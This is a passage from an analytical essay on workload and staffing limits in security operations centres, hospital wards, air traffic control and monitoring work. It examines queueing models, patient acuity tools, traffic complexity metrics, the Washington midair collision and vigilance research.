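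With 288 usable minutes per analyst, an organisation would need about 28 analysts on duty each day to investigate the 1,600 alerts in the Ponemon survey at five minutes per alert, or 111 at 20 minutes. According to the SANS Institute paper, 4,500 alerts at ten minutes each would take nearly 94 people working without a break. With 288 usable minutes per person, it would take 156. Few organisations would hire that many people to read mostly harmless alerts, so SOCs with large volumes usually have to merge alerts, close some automatically or leave some unread.

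A deadline can lower the limit further. Capita, for example, had one analyst per shift and a one-hour target for 95% of high-priority alerts. In the simple queueing model, meeting that target requires alerts to take no more than 20 minutes on average from arrival to completion. An analyst who spends an average of five minutes on each alert can meet the target while busy up to 75% of the time. If the work itself averages 20 minutes, the analyst can't meet it at any realistic workload, because there is no time left for alerts to wait. A larger team sharing one queue would do better, since an alert waits only when everyone is busy.

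Rajesh Ganesan, Ankit Shah, Sushil Jajodia and colleagues have developed more detailed staffing models along these lines. One measures the total time an alert spends waiting and being investigated, which is T in the queueing formula. Another defines risk as the percentage of significant alerts that analysts do not examine thoroughly. It schedules analysts with different levels of expertise to keep that percentage below a chosen limit as the number of alerts changes from day to day. Such a model still needs realistic investigation times, and the organisation must decide how much risk to accept.

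These calculations leave out fatigue. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025) describes a test by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which gave 148 security staff simulated investigations to compare people using one company's AI product with people using ordinary tools. In the group with ordinary tools, investigations became 29% less complete over the scenarios, and the written steps became 27% shorter, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue*. Fatigue is a likely cause, though the later scenarios may also have been harder. A SOC that counts only closed alerts would not notice this decline and might even record it as an improvement, because less thorough investigations usually take less time.

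## Why patients, aircraft and alerts do not all count the same

A ratio based on an average time per patient, aircraft or alert works only while the mix stays the same. If a ward's patients become frailer, or more of a sector's aircraft are climbing, the same number of patients or aircraft takes more work. To account for this, hospitals weight patients by the nursing time they need, and air traffic researchers consider other features of the traffic as well as the number of aircraft. SOCs mostly rank alerts by how dangerous they look, which is a poor guide to how long they take.

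### From patient categories to staff numbers

Most acute hospitals in England use the Safer Nursing Care Tool, which comes from the chief nurses of a group of leading teaching hospitals. The Shelford Group's *Safer Nursing Care Tool Implementation Resource Pack* (2013) describes an earlier version, in which senior ward nurses go from bed to bed at 3 p.m. every weekday for at least 20 days, at least twice a year, and assign each patient to one of five levels. Each level has a multiplier, the number of full-time staff the ward must employ for each patient at that level. The multipliers cover both nurses and assistants and include 22% extra for holidays, training and other absence.

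The last column of the table converts the multipliers into hours of care, using the method in Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2020), *Performance of the Safer Nursing Care Tool to measure nurse staffing requirements*. The method removes the 22% and spreads a 37.5-hour working week over seven days.

| Level | Patient | Multiplier | Hours of care a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Needs normal ward care | 0.99 | 4.3 |
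| 1a | Acutely ill or unstable | 1.39 | 6.1 |
| 1b | Stable, but depends on nurses for most daily activities | 1.72 | 7.6 |
| 2 | Has one failing organ system or needs help with breathing | 1.97 | 8.7 |
| 3 | Needs advanced breathing support or has several failing organs | 5.96 | 26.2 |

The pack's example is a 28-bed ward with 12 patients at Level 0, seven at 1a, eight at 1b and one at Level 2. The ward needs 11.88 + 9.73 + 13.76 + 1.97 = 37.34 full-time staff. They provide about 164 hours of care a day, so on average just under seven people, including assistants, are on duty. The ward would need 27.7 staff if all 28 patients were at Level 0 and 48.2 if all were at Level 1b.

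These weights measure time, not danger, so a stable patient who can't wash or walk alone counts for more than a patient who may suddenly get worse.

The multipliers in the table are out of date. According to NHS England's *Safer nursing care tool*, a 2023 update replaced all earlier versions for adult wards. The new version has levels for patients who need one-to-one care and a separate section for wards with single rooms (Shelford Group, *Improving adult inpatient wards and adult acute assessment units*).

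Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Staffing level tool methodologies and multipliers* (2026) gives Scotland's current multipliers and the formula behind them. Observers time the direct care that patients at each level receive. Suppose a patient receives ten minutes of direct care an hour, or 28 hours a week. If direct care is half of what staff do, that patient accounts for 56 hours of work. Adding a net 20% for absence gives 67 hours, which is 1.9 full-time staff on a 36-hour week.

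On a general medical ward, the Scottish multipliers range from 0.43 for an independent patient to 2.67 for a highly dependent one, with 6.19 for constant one-to-one care. On small wards, an independent patient counts as 1.80, slightly more than a patient at the next level of dependency (1.75). The high figure may reflect the minimum number of staff a small ward needs however well its patients are, but it is odd that the more dependent patient counts for less.

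The formula is based on the care that staff gave, which may be less than patients needed. If the observed wards were short of nurses, the recommended staffing will also be too low. The English tool's developers tried to avoid this by calibrating it on wards that met a set quality standard.

### Whether the weights predict overload on a ward

Griffiths and colleagues tested the English tool on 81 wards in four hospital trusts during 2017. The nurse in charge scored the patients and recorded whether there had been enough staff for good care. For each hour per patient per day that registered nursing fell short of the tool's requirement, the odds that the nurse in charge reported enough staff were 11% lower, and the odds that nurses had left necessary care undone were 14% higher.

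The tool therefore tracks workload to some extent. But reports kept improving as staffing rose above the recommended level, with no sign of levelling off, so that level does not mark the point at which a ward has enough staff. The tool also misses some kinds of work. At the same shortfall, nurses on surgical wards had 46% lower odds of reporting enough staff than those on other wards. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that arranging transport and escorting patients around operations may be part of the reason.

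The study did not compare the tool with a plain count of nursing hours per patient, so it can't show how much the weights add. Another problem is that researchers usually test such tools against nurses' own judgement. The review *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools* describes only one exception among its example validation studies. A tool validated by its agreement with nurses can make their judgement more consistent between wards, but it can't do much to correct it.

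### The Catalan study

Juvé-Udina, Adamuz and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, used patients' deaths instead. They analysed 183,085 adults admitted to eight public hospitals in Catalonia in 2016 and 2017. They used the main problem in each patient's first nursing care plan to work out how many hours of registered nursing the patient required each day. They then divided the hours available per patient on the ward by the hours required, and called the result coverage.

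Patients required 4.5 hours a day on average, and the wards had 2.6 available. Patients with coverage above 90% had 0.41 times the risk of dying in hospital (interval 0.37 to 0.45), after adjustment for age, sex, reason for admission and several other differences.

Patients with lower coverage were 2.4 times as likely to die. The roster studies found much smaller effects. Morioka and colleagues found 12% more deaths among patients exposed to understaffing, and the daily figure from Saville and colleagues implies a hazard of death about 46% higher after five understaffed days. We might expect a larger effect in Catalonia, where an ordinary ward had 10.5 patients per nurse, but probably not a 2.4-fold increase.

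The likeliest explanation is the way the study calculates coverage. Three of its six acuity groups show the problem:

| Acuity group | Hours required | Hours available | Coverage | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute (least ill) | 2.7 | 2.5 | 90.5% | 0.2% |
| Intermediate | 6.1 | 2.8 | 46.5% | 3.3% |
| Preintensive | 7.9 | 2.4 | 30.3% | 5.5% |

The hours available hardly differed, so coverage mostly reflected how ill the patient was. Patients with high coverage tended to need little nursing and would have been less likely to die on any ward. The researchers did not adjust for acuity or other illnesses, even though only 5% of the acute group had a high score for severity or risk of death, compared with 68% of the preintensive group.

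The researchers also chose the 90% cut-off based on where deaths and complications were lowest in the same data, which tends to exaggerate the difference. The study is cross-sectional, so it does not show what happens when a ward's staffing changes. A better test would compare equally ill patients on wards with more and fewer nurses.

The staffing figures are more convincing than the figure for deaths. Patients who needed 7.9 hours of nursing and patients who needed 2.7 were on wards with about the same number of nursing hours per patient. The hospitals were staffing roughly by the number of patients, whatever their condition. Nurses may have given the sickest patients more than an equal share of their time, but the study did not measure that.

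### Dynamic density

Researchers can test a weighted count more directly in air traffic control, because they can replay recorded traffic and ask people to rate it. Dynamic density is a score for how difficult the traffic in a sector is at a given moment. It combines the number of aircraft with features such as:

- how many are climbing or descending, and so passing through heights that other aircraft use;
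- how close they are to each other;
- how much their speeds differ, since fast aircraft catch up with slow ones;
- the angles at which their routes cross, because a controller can easily miss two aircraft converging at a shallow angle;
- how many are near the sector's edge, where controllers have to coordinate with their neighbours.

The score is a weighted sum of these features. In the Lincoln Laboratory model, work also rises faster than the number of aircraft because of the squared conflict term. However, that model uses an average rate of conflicts rather than the aircraft's actual positions.

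Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues (1998) developed an early version of the dynamic density metric at NASA, with one term for density and eight for complexity. In *Dynamic Density: An Air Traffic Management Metric*, they report that the complexity terms, weighted equally, accounted for an average of 22% of the variance in controllers' activity that density alone did not explain. Weights fitted to the data accounted for more of this variance.

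*Dynamic Density* (Kopardekar and Magyarits, 2002) describes a larger test comparing four such scores. At four US control centres, 72 controllers and supervisors watched replays of traffic from 36 sectors and rated its complexity every two minutes, giving more than 6,400 ratings. A model based only on the number of aircraft had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. A model combining the variables from all four scores had a correlation of 0.62. The aircraft count therefore explains about 23% of the variation in the ratings and the combined model about 39%, based on the squares of the correlations.

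A model with dozens of variables will fit the data used to build it better than a model with one, so the researchers set aside 12 of the 72 traffic samples for testing. The weighted score was closer to the ratings on those too. It also did better with forecasts up to two hours ahead, with a correlation of 0.63 compared with 0.41. This matters because traffic managers have to act before the aircraft arrive. Some features can't be predicted that far ahead, and partly for this reason *Dynamic density and complexity metrics realtime traffic flow management*, a MITRE study, screened possible measures and kept 12 of them.

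Even the best model left most of the variation unexplained. The scores worked best at Denver and worst at Cleveland, which suggests that they left out something about Cleveland's traffic. Weights improved predictions of how hard the traffic looked, but the people rating it were watching traffic that someone else had already handled, so the test doesn't show when a controller would start making mistakes.

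### Raising traffic until controllers stopped

A simulation at the FAA's technical centre in New Jersey, with results published in 2008, came closer to answering that question. Twelve controllers worked an invented sector with a MAP value of 21. Each run began with five aircraft and could reach 50 after 50 minutes. Controllers rated their workload from 1 to 10 every two minutes and ended the run when they felt they could not manage any more.

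A model using complexity explained 74% of the variation in workload ratings, compared with 65% for one using the number of aircraft. Both models also included the number of people working the sector and whether they could message pilots by data link. The aircraft count predicted workload much better than in the replays, probably because traffic rose steadily in every run and workload rose with it.

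Most runs ended with more than 21 aircraft, but a few ended with fewer. The average complexity score when controllers stopped was between 5 and 9. Aircraft came too close to each other twice at a score of 4, with more cases at higher scores. There were no cases below 4, with up to about 24 aircraft in the sector. Controllers therefore kept going at levels of complexity where errors were already occurring, so the most they felt able to manage is not a safe limit.

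A real control centre could not adopt the figure of 24. The controllers were using unfamiliar displays in unfamiliar airspace, which may have caused some of the errors. On the other hand, data link made the traffic easier to handle.

### Severity scores and tiers

A SOC's severity score ranks an alert by the harm the threat could do if it is real. The score helps analysts decide which alert to open first, but it is a poor guide to workload. An apparent database attack would usually rank high, yet an analyst who recognises that "drop table" refers to a product can close the alert in seconds. A high score also doesn't ensure that an analyst is free to respond. At Capita, a high-priority alert waited 58 hours for a response.

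The tiers of analysts are closer to a measure of time, because senior analysts get the alerts that first-line analysts couldn't close. In the earlier example, triage takes five minutes and an investigation takes another 45, so an alert that ends at triage can count as 1 and one that needs investigation as 10.

Nurses can usually see on admission that a patient can't walk, but nobody knows which alerts are worth 10 until someone has triaged them. A SOC with good records could estimate the weight from the type of alert. Alerts from a detection rule take 5.9 minutes each on average if 2% of them lead to an investigation, and 23 minutes if 40% do.

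Such weights would apply only to the SOC that measured them, since the time depends on what the analyst knows about the organisation.

Links between aircraft or between alerts also change the total. Aircraft whose paths cross take more work than the same number on separate paths, but alerts from the same attack usually take less work when handled together. Triaging the roughly 1,100 alerts from the Illinois break-in separately, at five minutes each, would have taken 92 hours, or 19 analysts' shifts. A SOC that weights alerts one by one would therefore badly overestimate the work unless it grouped related alerts first.

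### A count that people can check, or one that fits the work

An inspector can check a limit of five patients per nurse by counting patients and reading the roster. To check a limit that weights patients by score, the inspector also has to trust the scores, and small differences of opinion about them can have large effects.

In Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Adult in patient tool and Small Wards Data Capture template* (2026), a bath that needs two carers scores one point more than a bath that needs one. A patient with a total of 13 points is at Level 2, and a patient with 14 is at Level 3. On a general medical ward, that one point raises the recommended staffing for the patient from 0.90 to 1.58.

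The nurses who score patients have a reason to score high, because their ward may get more staff. The Shelford Group's pack allows no more than three scorers per ward and requires someone to check the quality of the data. It also advises wards not to treat a single jump in acuity as evidence that they need more staff. English hospitals themselves have no financial reason to inflate the scores, because the scores don't affect their payments. SOCs can have the opposite incentive. If managers judge a team by how quickly it handles high-priority alerts, the team can improve its results by labelling fewer alerts high-priority.

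Even honest scores are imprecise. Griffiths and colleagues found that the minimum of 20 days' scoring typically estimates the staff a ward needs only to within one and a half full-time posts either way. They also cite a case in which a new tool produced a staffing estimate twice as high as the old one's for wards with low-acuity patients.

Managers can then overrule the result, as Shrewsbury and Telford Hospital NHS Trust's *Bi-annual Nurse Staffing Review Appendices 1&2* (2025) shows. One surgical ward had more staff than the tool recommended. The trust kept them because they also prepared patients for surgery, and the tool didn't count those patients. On another ward the tool recommended more staff than the budget allowed, and the trust decided to focus on filling vacancies. Both decisions may have been sensible, but an outsider would find it hard to tell a good exception from one made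 to save money.

Scotland's staffing law relies on a weighted staffing tool. Its statutory guidance says hospitals should run the tool for two weeks at least once a year, alongside nurses' professional judgement (Healthcare Improvement Scotland, *Small Wards Staffing Level Tool User Guide*, 2026). A regulator can easily check whether a hospital followed this guidance, but not whether it had enough nurses as a result.

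The FAA's present threshold combines the two approaches, because analysts do the weighting in advance and traffic managers get a single number. *Workload-Based Capacity for Air Traffic Management* describes a model of this kind, built by MITRE, which uses the time controllers spend on tasks to compare sectors of any size. The single number is easy to use, but it is an average, so it is too high for the most difficult traffic. In ICAO's example, a sector with that traffic could be three aircraft over its proper limit before managers got a warning.

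## Surges, turnover and the need for spare capacity

Weighting patients or aircraft by the work they require corrects one fault of a simple count, but the ratio is still an average over time. A nurse whose patient load suits the ward's average day will have too much to do on many days, and an air traffic controller can go from comfortable to overloaded within minutes. How often this happens depends on how unevenly work arrives and how much spare time the person has.

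### Two people who are equally busy

In 1961 the British mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for how long a task waits, on average, before someone starts it. Technion's *Non-Parametric Models of a Service System*, a set of lecture notes from an Israeli university, gives it in a form equivalent to

W ≈ S × U/(1 − U) × (A² + B²)/2

W is the average wait, S the average task time and U the utilisation. A measures how much the gaps between arrivals vary, and B how much the task times vary. Each is the standard deviation divided by the average, so it is 0 if every gap or task is the same length. In the simple queueing model used earlier, A and B are both 1, so the last factor equals 1, and adding the average task time to the wait gives the earlier result, S ÷ (1 − U).

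Suppose two people each get eight six-minute tasks an hour, but one person's work arrives steadily and the other's comes in bursts.

| | Steady work | Bursty work |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 80% | 80% |
| Variation in arrivals (A) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Variation in task times (B) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average wait before the task starts | 6 minutes | 60 minutes |

These jobs are not equally safe, even though they have the same ratio and the same utilisation. To bring the second person's average wait down to six minutes, a manager would have to cut that person's utilisation to roughly 30%.

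Uneven task times can delay work as much as uneven arrivals. *Queue & AI* applies this to people who check drafts written by an AI system. Suppose that tasks arrive at random, 4.8 an hour, and take ten minutes each by hand, with a standard deviation of five minutes. With AI, each takes four minutes to check, but one in 20 contains an error that the checker misses and that later takes 100 minutes to repair. The average time per task falls from ten minutes to nine, and utilisation falls from 80% to 72%, but the average wait rises from 25 minutes to about 79 because other tasks wait behind the long repairs. In the paper's mathematical model, a reviewer with a long queue does best by letting more drafts through unchecked. This result does not come from observing real reviewers, but it suggests that checking may weaken when the most drafts are waiting.

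Kingman's approximation assumes that the average arrival rate stays the same. In a real surge it rises, and if it exceeds what the person can handle, a backlog builds up. If 16 six-minute tasks arrive in one hour instead of eight, they bring 96 minutes of work, and 36 minutes of work is left at the end of the hour. Clearing that backlog takes three hours for someone who is normally busy 80% of the time, and so has 12 spare minutes an hour, but only 72 minutes for someone who is normally busy half the time.

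### Patients who come and go

A nurse can have five patients at both the start and the end of a shift but care for eight in total, because three went home and three others took their beds. The nurse has met the legal ratio throughout, but each discharge needs instructions and paperwork, and each new patient needs an assessment by someone who doesn't know them yet.

Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality*, measured both this turnover and ordinary understaffing. They followed 197,961 admissions to 43 units of a large American teaching hospital from 2003 to 2006, and worked out each patient's unit for every eight-hour shift. A shift counted as understaffed if registered nurses' total hours were at least eight hours (one nurse's shift) below the target set using the hospital's patient classification system. It counted as high-turnover if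 the unit had unusually many admissions, transfers and discharges for its number of patients.

A patient's hazard of death rose by 2% (interval 1% to 3%) for each understaffed shift the patient had been through, and by 4% (2% to 6%) for each high-turnover shift. Since 1.9% of patients died in hospital, the 4% increase amounts to less than one extra death per thousand patients for each high-turnover shift.

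Needleman and colleagues measured understaffing by comparing each shift's staffing with an estimate of what its patients needed. This improves on the roster studies described earlier, which compared each ward with its own usual staffing. The hospital had 39% fewer deaths than its mix of patients would predict, and its staffing was close to target on average. Even so, about a third of patients went through three or more understaffed shifts, which the hospital's average staffing would not have revealed.

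The turnover result is less certain. When the researchers counted only the six most recent shifts (two days), understaffing was still linked to a higher risk of death (5% per shift), but turnover was not. If rushed care on a hectic shift harms patients quickly, the turnover link should have appeared in those two days. A missed problem may take longer than that to kill someone, or patients who go through many busy shifts may differ in some way that the records don't show, such as having asked not to be resuscitated.

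*Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, a study from England, provides some support. It found that the hazard of death rose by 5% (interval 1% to 9%) for each day, among a patient's first five, on which admissions per registered nurse were more than a quarter above the ward's average. Admissions per nurse also rise when nurses are absent, so this measure doesn't isolate turnover completely. Still, two studies with different measures found effects in the same direction, and ratio laws largely leave turnover out. Needleman and colleagues add that the models hospitals use to forecast staffing rarely include it either. In their hospital, 15% of day shifts had high turnover but almost no night shifts did, which is another reason a nurse may be able to take more patients at night.

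### Rostering for more than the average day

Most staffing tools base the number of nurses a hospital employs on average demand, as Saville, Monks and colleagues (2020) note in *Costs and consequences of using average demand to plan baseline nurse staffing*. On busy days, managers can borrow nurses from quieter wards or hire temporary ones. Employing more nurses seems wasteful, and a hospital short of money might roster for a quiet day instead.

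Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Beyond ratios* with a computer simulation based on a year of data from general wards in three English hospitals. The patients' needs, as scored by the Safer Nursing Care Tool, varied from day to day, and a few staff called in sick at short notice. When a ward was more than 15% short, the simulated managers first moved staff from an overstaffed ward, then requested temporary staff from the hospital's own pool, and then from an outside agency. Fewer than half of the requests for temporary staff succeeded, as at one of the real hospitals.

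| Rostered staff | Staff cost per patient per day | Deaths compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|---|
| Low: 80% of average demand | £118 | 8.3% more |
| Standard: average demand | £133 | – |
| High: enough for 90% of days | £140 | 4.5% fewer |

Even with the standard plan, wards had on average 9% less staff than their patients needed. Temporary staff replaced only some of those who were off sick. On many wards, demand on the busiest days was also further above the average than demand on the quietest days was below it.

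The low plan saved money mainly because shifts went unfilled. Borrowing staff from other wards didn't help much, since few wards had anyone to lend. When Griffiths and colleagues assumed an unlimited supply of agency staff, the low plan saved only 1.6% of staff costs, and deaths were still 1.9% higher than with the standard plan. Managers called for help only when a shortfall was large, so small shortfalls remained. If heavy use of temporary staff also harms patients, as some research suggests, deaths would be about 15% higher.

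Moving from the standard plan to the high one cost £8,653 per life saved, after subtracting the value of shorter stays. The earlier roster studies gave reason to doubt savings of that kind, but without them the figure is still only £19,437. It depends more on how much understaffing raises the risk of death. Griffiths and colleagues calculated deaths from an earlier study at one of the hospitals, not from the simulation itself. With the lowest plausible effect from that study, the cost rises to about £27,000.

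The comparison covered only three plans, so it doesn't show that 90% is the best level, but it does make a good case for rostering above the average. On quiet days, the extra nurses can fill gaps on other wards or give more care on their own wards, which the staffing studies suggest benefits patients.

### Storms and bunched arrivals

Hospitals mostly face changes in demand, but in air traffic control, capacity can also change within an hour. Pilots steer around thunderstorms, so a storm takes part of a sector out of use and pushes the traffic into the rest.

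In the workload model of Welch and colleagues, 16 aircraft keep the team in a typical sector busy 79% of the time, and conflicts account for 38 of those percentage points. If a storm blocks half the sector, the conflict work doubles and the total rises to 117%. The team would then reach the 80% limit at about 12 aircraft. The real drop in capacity is probably larger, because this estimate leaves out pilots' calls to ask for new routes around the storm.

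Traffic managers respond by lowering the sector's alert threshold, for example from 16 aircraft to 12, and delaying or rerouting flights to stay below it. Splitting the sector between two teams helps less than usual because it adds controllers' time but no storm-free airspace, and aircraft avoiding a storm may keep crossing the new boundary.

At Reagan National Airport near Washington, the official arrival rate for runway 1 was 36 aircraft an hour in good weather and 30 in the worst conditions, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the January 2025 collision. In 2023 the controllers who guide aircraft towards the airport had asked for lower rates, including 32 in good weather. Airlines had switched to larger aircraft that often couldn't use the shorter runways, so more of the traffic needed runway 1. A tower manager told investigators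 that district management had called the request "too political". Three weeks after the collision, the FAA cut the good-weather rate to 30.

Like European entry counts, an hourly rate does not show when flights are bunched together. The airport may schedule up to 67 take-offs and landings an hour. Controllers said airlines often schedule their flights for a two-hour period in the second half of the first hour and the first half of the second. If every airline did so, 134 flights would fall within 60 minutes without either hour exceeding its limit. New York's LaGuardia Airport has limits for each half hour, and the NTSB recommended the same for Washington.

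It also recommended full use of a system that spreads out arrivals by giving each aircraft a time to reach a set point. In Kingman's terms, this reduces A without changing utilisation. The system had been at the approach control centre for at least ten years, and controllers were trained to use it, but the FAA had never switched it on.

### The collision near Washington

The tower's workload was one of several causes of the collision. The NTSB's summary page, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, first lists the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach path. But the investigation produced a rare, almost minute-by-minute record of the controller's workload, which shows that the surge was very short.

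| Minutes before the collision | Aircraft on the controller's frequencies | Of which helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 3 |
| 13 | 10 | 5 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 3½ | 10 | 4 |
| 1½ | 12 | 5 |

Radio calls took up 49% of the controller's time over the last 18 minutes and 60% over the last two. Brazil's formula for radar sectors sets the limit at 60%. The 18-minute average would have looked acceptable by that standard, though the comparison is loose because controlling from a tower is a different job.

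The tower's procedures normally called for separate helicopter and aeroplane positions until 9:30 p.m. on weekdays, but supervisors could assign both to one controller. They had done so for all but about 80 minutes of that day. Some controllers preferred the combined position when there were few helicopters, because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague.

The tower was below its target staffing overall, but the NTSB concluded that this was not why the positions were combined. Enough people were on duty that evening, and three qualified controllers were on a break when the aircraft collided. The NTSB also concluded that the positions should have been separate, given the volume and complexity of the traffic. One controller would then have handled seven aeroplanes and a second controller five helicopters. The NTSB said only that, with separate positions, the helicopter crew "might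 have received a more timely and effective traffic advisory".

Nobody split the positions because nobody saw the need in time. The controller considered asking for a split when traffic first peaked, but then a helicopter left; the controller would have asked if two more had arrived. The supervisor remembered only "one helicopter at a time" in the hour before the accident. The supervisor had been in that role for more than two hours, which the NTSB thought had probably reduced their alertness. Wilson, who led the work on controllers' performance, told the board that the tower's procedures gave supervisors no guidance or tool for judging risk as it changed.

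The last rise, from 8 aircraft to 12, took less than six minutes. In that time a controller would have had to return from the break, learn where everything was and take over a radio frequency. Staff on a break are spare capacity only if someone calls them before the surge, much like the temporary nurses in the simulation. A rule that separates the positions at a set number of aircraft, or at set hours without exceptions, would depend less on an overloaded controller or a tired supervisor noticing the need. It would also keep a second controller at the desk through many quiet hours.

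### One event, a thousand alerts

Alerts come in bursts because one cause can trigger many of them. An attacker who gets into one machine usually tries others, as in the Illinois break-in, and each attempt can trigger several rules. A faulty rule can also cause a burst. If a new rule wrongly flags a routine software update as an attack, and 2,000 laptops install the update one morning, the SOC gets 2,000 alerts. An analyst who recognises the common cause can close them together within minutes, but could close an unrelated real alert with them. Robotaxi companies face similar surges when one event causes many cars to send help requests at once.

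A SOC can watch for overload by tracking the length of its queue or the delay before analysts respond. Queue length gives an early warning because it can be used to estimate the delay. If 40 alerts are waiting and the team completes eight an hour, a new alert that takes its turn will wait about five hours. But queue length overstates the work when most of the alerts are duplicates.

Average delay can rise too late to serve as a warning. SOCs usually calculate it from alerts that analysts have already handled, so it leaves out those still in the queue, which have the longest waits in a surge. At Capita, the alert about the attack would not have counted towards such an average for 58 hours. The age of the oldest unopened high-priority alert does not have this lag. Slower warnings are still useful for deciding how many staff to hire, and Capita had months of them before the attack.

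### Where the risk goes

When spare capacity runs out, each profession has a way to limit the work. A security operations center lets alerts wait, a hospital closes beds, and traffic managers delay aircraft. The risk remains in each case, but different people bear it.

Leaving alerts in the queue is the easiest option, because it needs no decision and nobody outside the SOC notices. The risk passes to the people whose data the organisation holds, who don't know about the queue and can't do anything about it.

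When a ward closes beds to keep its nurse-to-patient ratio, the patients who would have filled them wait in the emergency department, in an ambulance or at home for a postponed operation. Some will be with staff who are even busier than the ward's nurses, and some will have nobody watching them. Studies that only track patients once they reach a ward leave out any harm done during the wait, so a strict ratio can look safer than it is if hospitals meet it by closing beds.

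Delaying a flight before take-off comes closest to removing the danger. A parked aircraft can't collide with anything in the air, and the delay mostly wastes time and money. But managers have to act early, because an aircraft already in flight needs fuel, airspace and a controller's attention while it waits. The approach controllers at Washington had little room to hold aircraft, so they passed bunched arrivals on to the tower. Tower controllers had asked for at least four miles between arrivals, but in the half hour or so before the collision, 9 of 16 came in closer than that.

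Aeroplanes were also waiting to take off, so the tower controller made room in the usual way, by asking arriving pilots to switch from runway 1 to runway 33. The first crew declined. The second crew, on flight 5342, agreed, and their new approach crossed the helicopter route.

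## Watching for rare events among false alarms

Some supervision involves very few tasks. A technician watching hospital heart monitors can go a long time without having to act, so their utilisation is low, but they can still miss a cardiac arrest. A time budget is a poor way to set a ratio for this kind of work, because the main danger is failing to notice a problem rather than lacking the time to deal with it.

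### Why people miss what they are looking for

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators hunting submarines missed more of them later in a watch. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial in one-second steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, with little change after that. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. It more or less disappeared when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

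Watchers may start to miss signals because they get worse at telling them from ordinary events, or because they want stronger evidence before they report one. According to *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, researchers have usually blamed the first cause in fast tasks that rely on memory, but recent work suggests that the second can look the same in the data. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) point to a related weakness in the usual tests. These rely on the watcher reporting a target, so someone who checked and rightly saw nothing leaves the same record as someone whose mind had wandered.

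Security work shows the same decline. In *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2014), people monitored a simulated network for 40 minutes. Detection fell over the session, and was worse when signals were rarer and when events came faster.

People are more likely to miss rare targets, even when they haven't been watching for long. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people looked for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

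In *Hacking The Human*, participants handled 300 simulated work emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails. A filter that removes most attacks could therefore make people worse at spotting the ones that get through. The filter is still worth having because it leaves fewer attacks to miss. By Wolfe's figures, cutting the targets in 1,000 pictures from 100 to 10 cuts the number missed from 16 to 3, although searchers are nearly twice as likely to miss each remaining target.

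### Following moving objects by eye

How many moving objects a person can track at once depends on how fast they move. In a 1988 experiment, Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm showed people ten identical objects, marked some of them as targets, and then set all ten moving at random. People could follow up to five targets well enough to tell later whether a change had happened to a target or to one of the others. This experiment is one source of the claim that nobody can keep track of more than four or five things at once. A 2007 study by George Alvarez and Steven Franconeri found that people could follow about eight objects if they moved slowly but only one if they moved very fast.

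Neither figure can be used as a staffing ratio, because the objects in these experiments looked identical and anyone who lost track of one could not find it again. On a controller's screen, each aircraft has a label with its flight number and height, so the controller can look away, deal with another flight and come back. This is how a team can handle a sector with 18 aircraft. The limit would matter more if the labels disappeared and the controller had to remember which dot was which.

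The figure also doesn't mean that five items are safe to supervise. California allows an intensive care nurse only two patients because of how much care each one needs, although the nurse could easily keep five in view.

### One technician and 48 heart traces

Watching hospital telemetry is one of the real jobs closest to a vigilance experiment. Patients wear a portable device that sends their heart trace to a central screen. In many hospitals a technician, often in another part of the building, watches dozens of traces and phones the ward when one looks dangerous. A proposal for a trial of these workloads, listed in the grant database Grantome, suggests that hospitals had set them by what the technology allowed rather than by what a person could watch.

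In *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015), Noa Segall and colleagues assigned 42 telemetry technicians and cardiac nurses to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients in a four-hour simulation. The heart traces were recordings from real patients, except for one simulated patient who went into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. Participants also kept records and made phone calls, as they would at work. The researchers measured how long each person took to report the fibrillation.

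Responses became slower as the number of patients rose. The goal was to report the arrest in less than 20 seconds, and participants with 48 patients failed to do so significantly more often than those with any other load. Participants with more patients were also worse at recognising less critical events.

The trial is good evidence that the ratio matters, because the researchers varied it themselves while the work stayed the same. Most nurse staffing studies can't do that. But it doesn't show that 40 patients are safe. Sandau and Funk (2019), in *What Happened on Telemetry?*, cite the trial as evidence of significant delays above 40 patients, which could suggest a threshold there. With only about eight people at each load, the trial could easily have missed a real difference between 16 patients and 40. The apparent limit might also have been different if the goal had been 15 seconds.

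More patients also meant more calls and records, so the trial doesn't show whether people failed to notice the arrest or were delayed by other work. If other work was the main problem, giving the paperwork to someone else might help as much as reducing the number of patients.

Some hospitals have used the highest load in the trial. Medical Xpress (2016) describes a central unit at the Cleveland Clinic where each technician monitored up to 48 patients, with lead technicians supervising. Over 13 months, the unit sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units, or about 43 an hour. Emergency teams went to 979 patients whose heart rate or rhythm had changed within the previous hour, and the central unit had detected the change and notified the ward in 79% of those cases. The clinic later reported that this had risen to 84%. We can't tell from these figures how many of the missed cases a technician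 with 24 patients would have caught.

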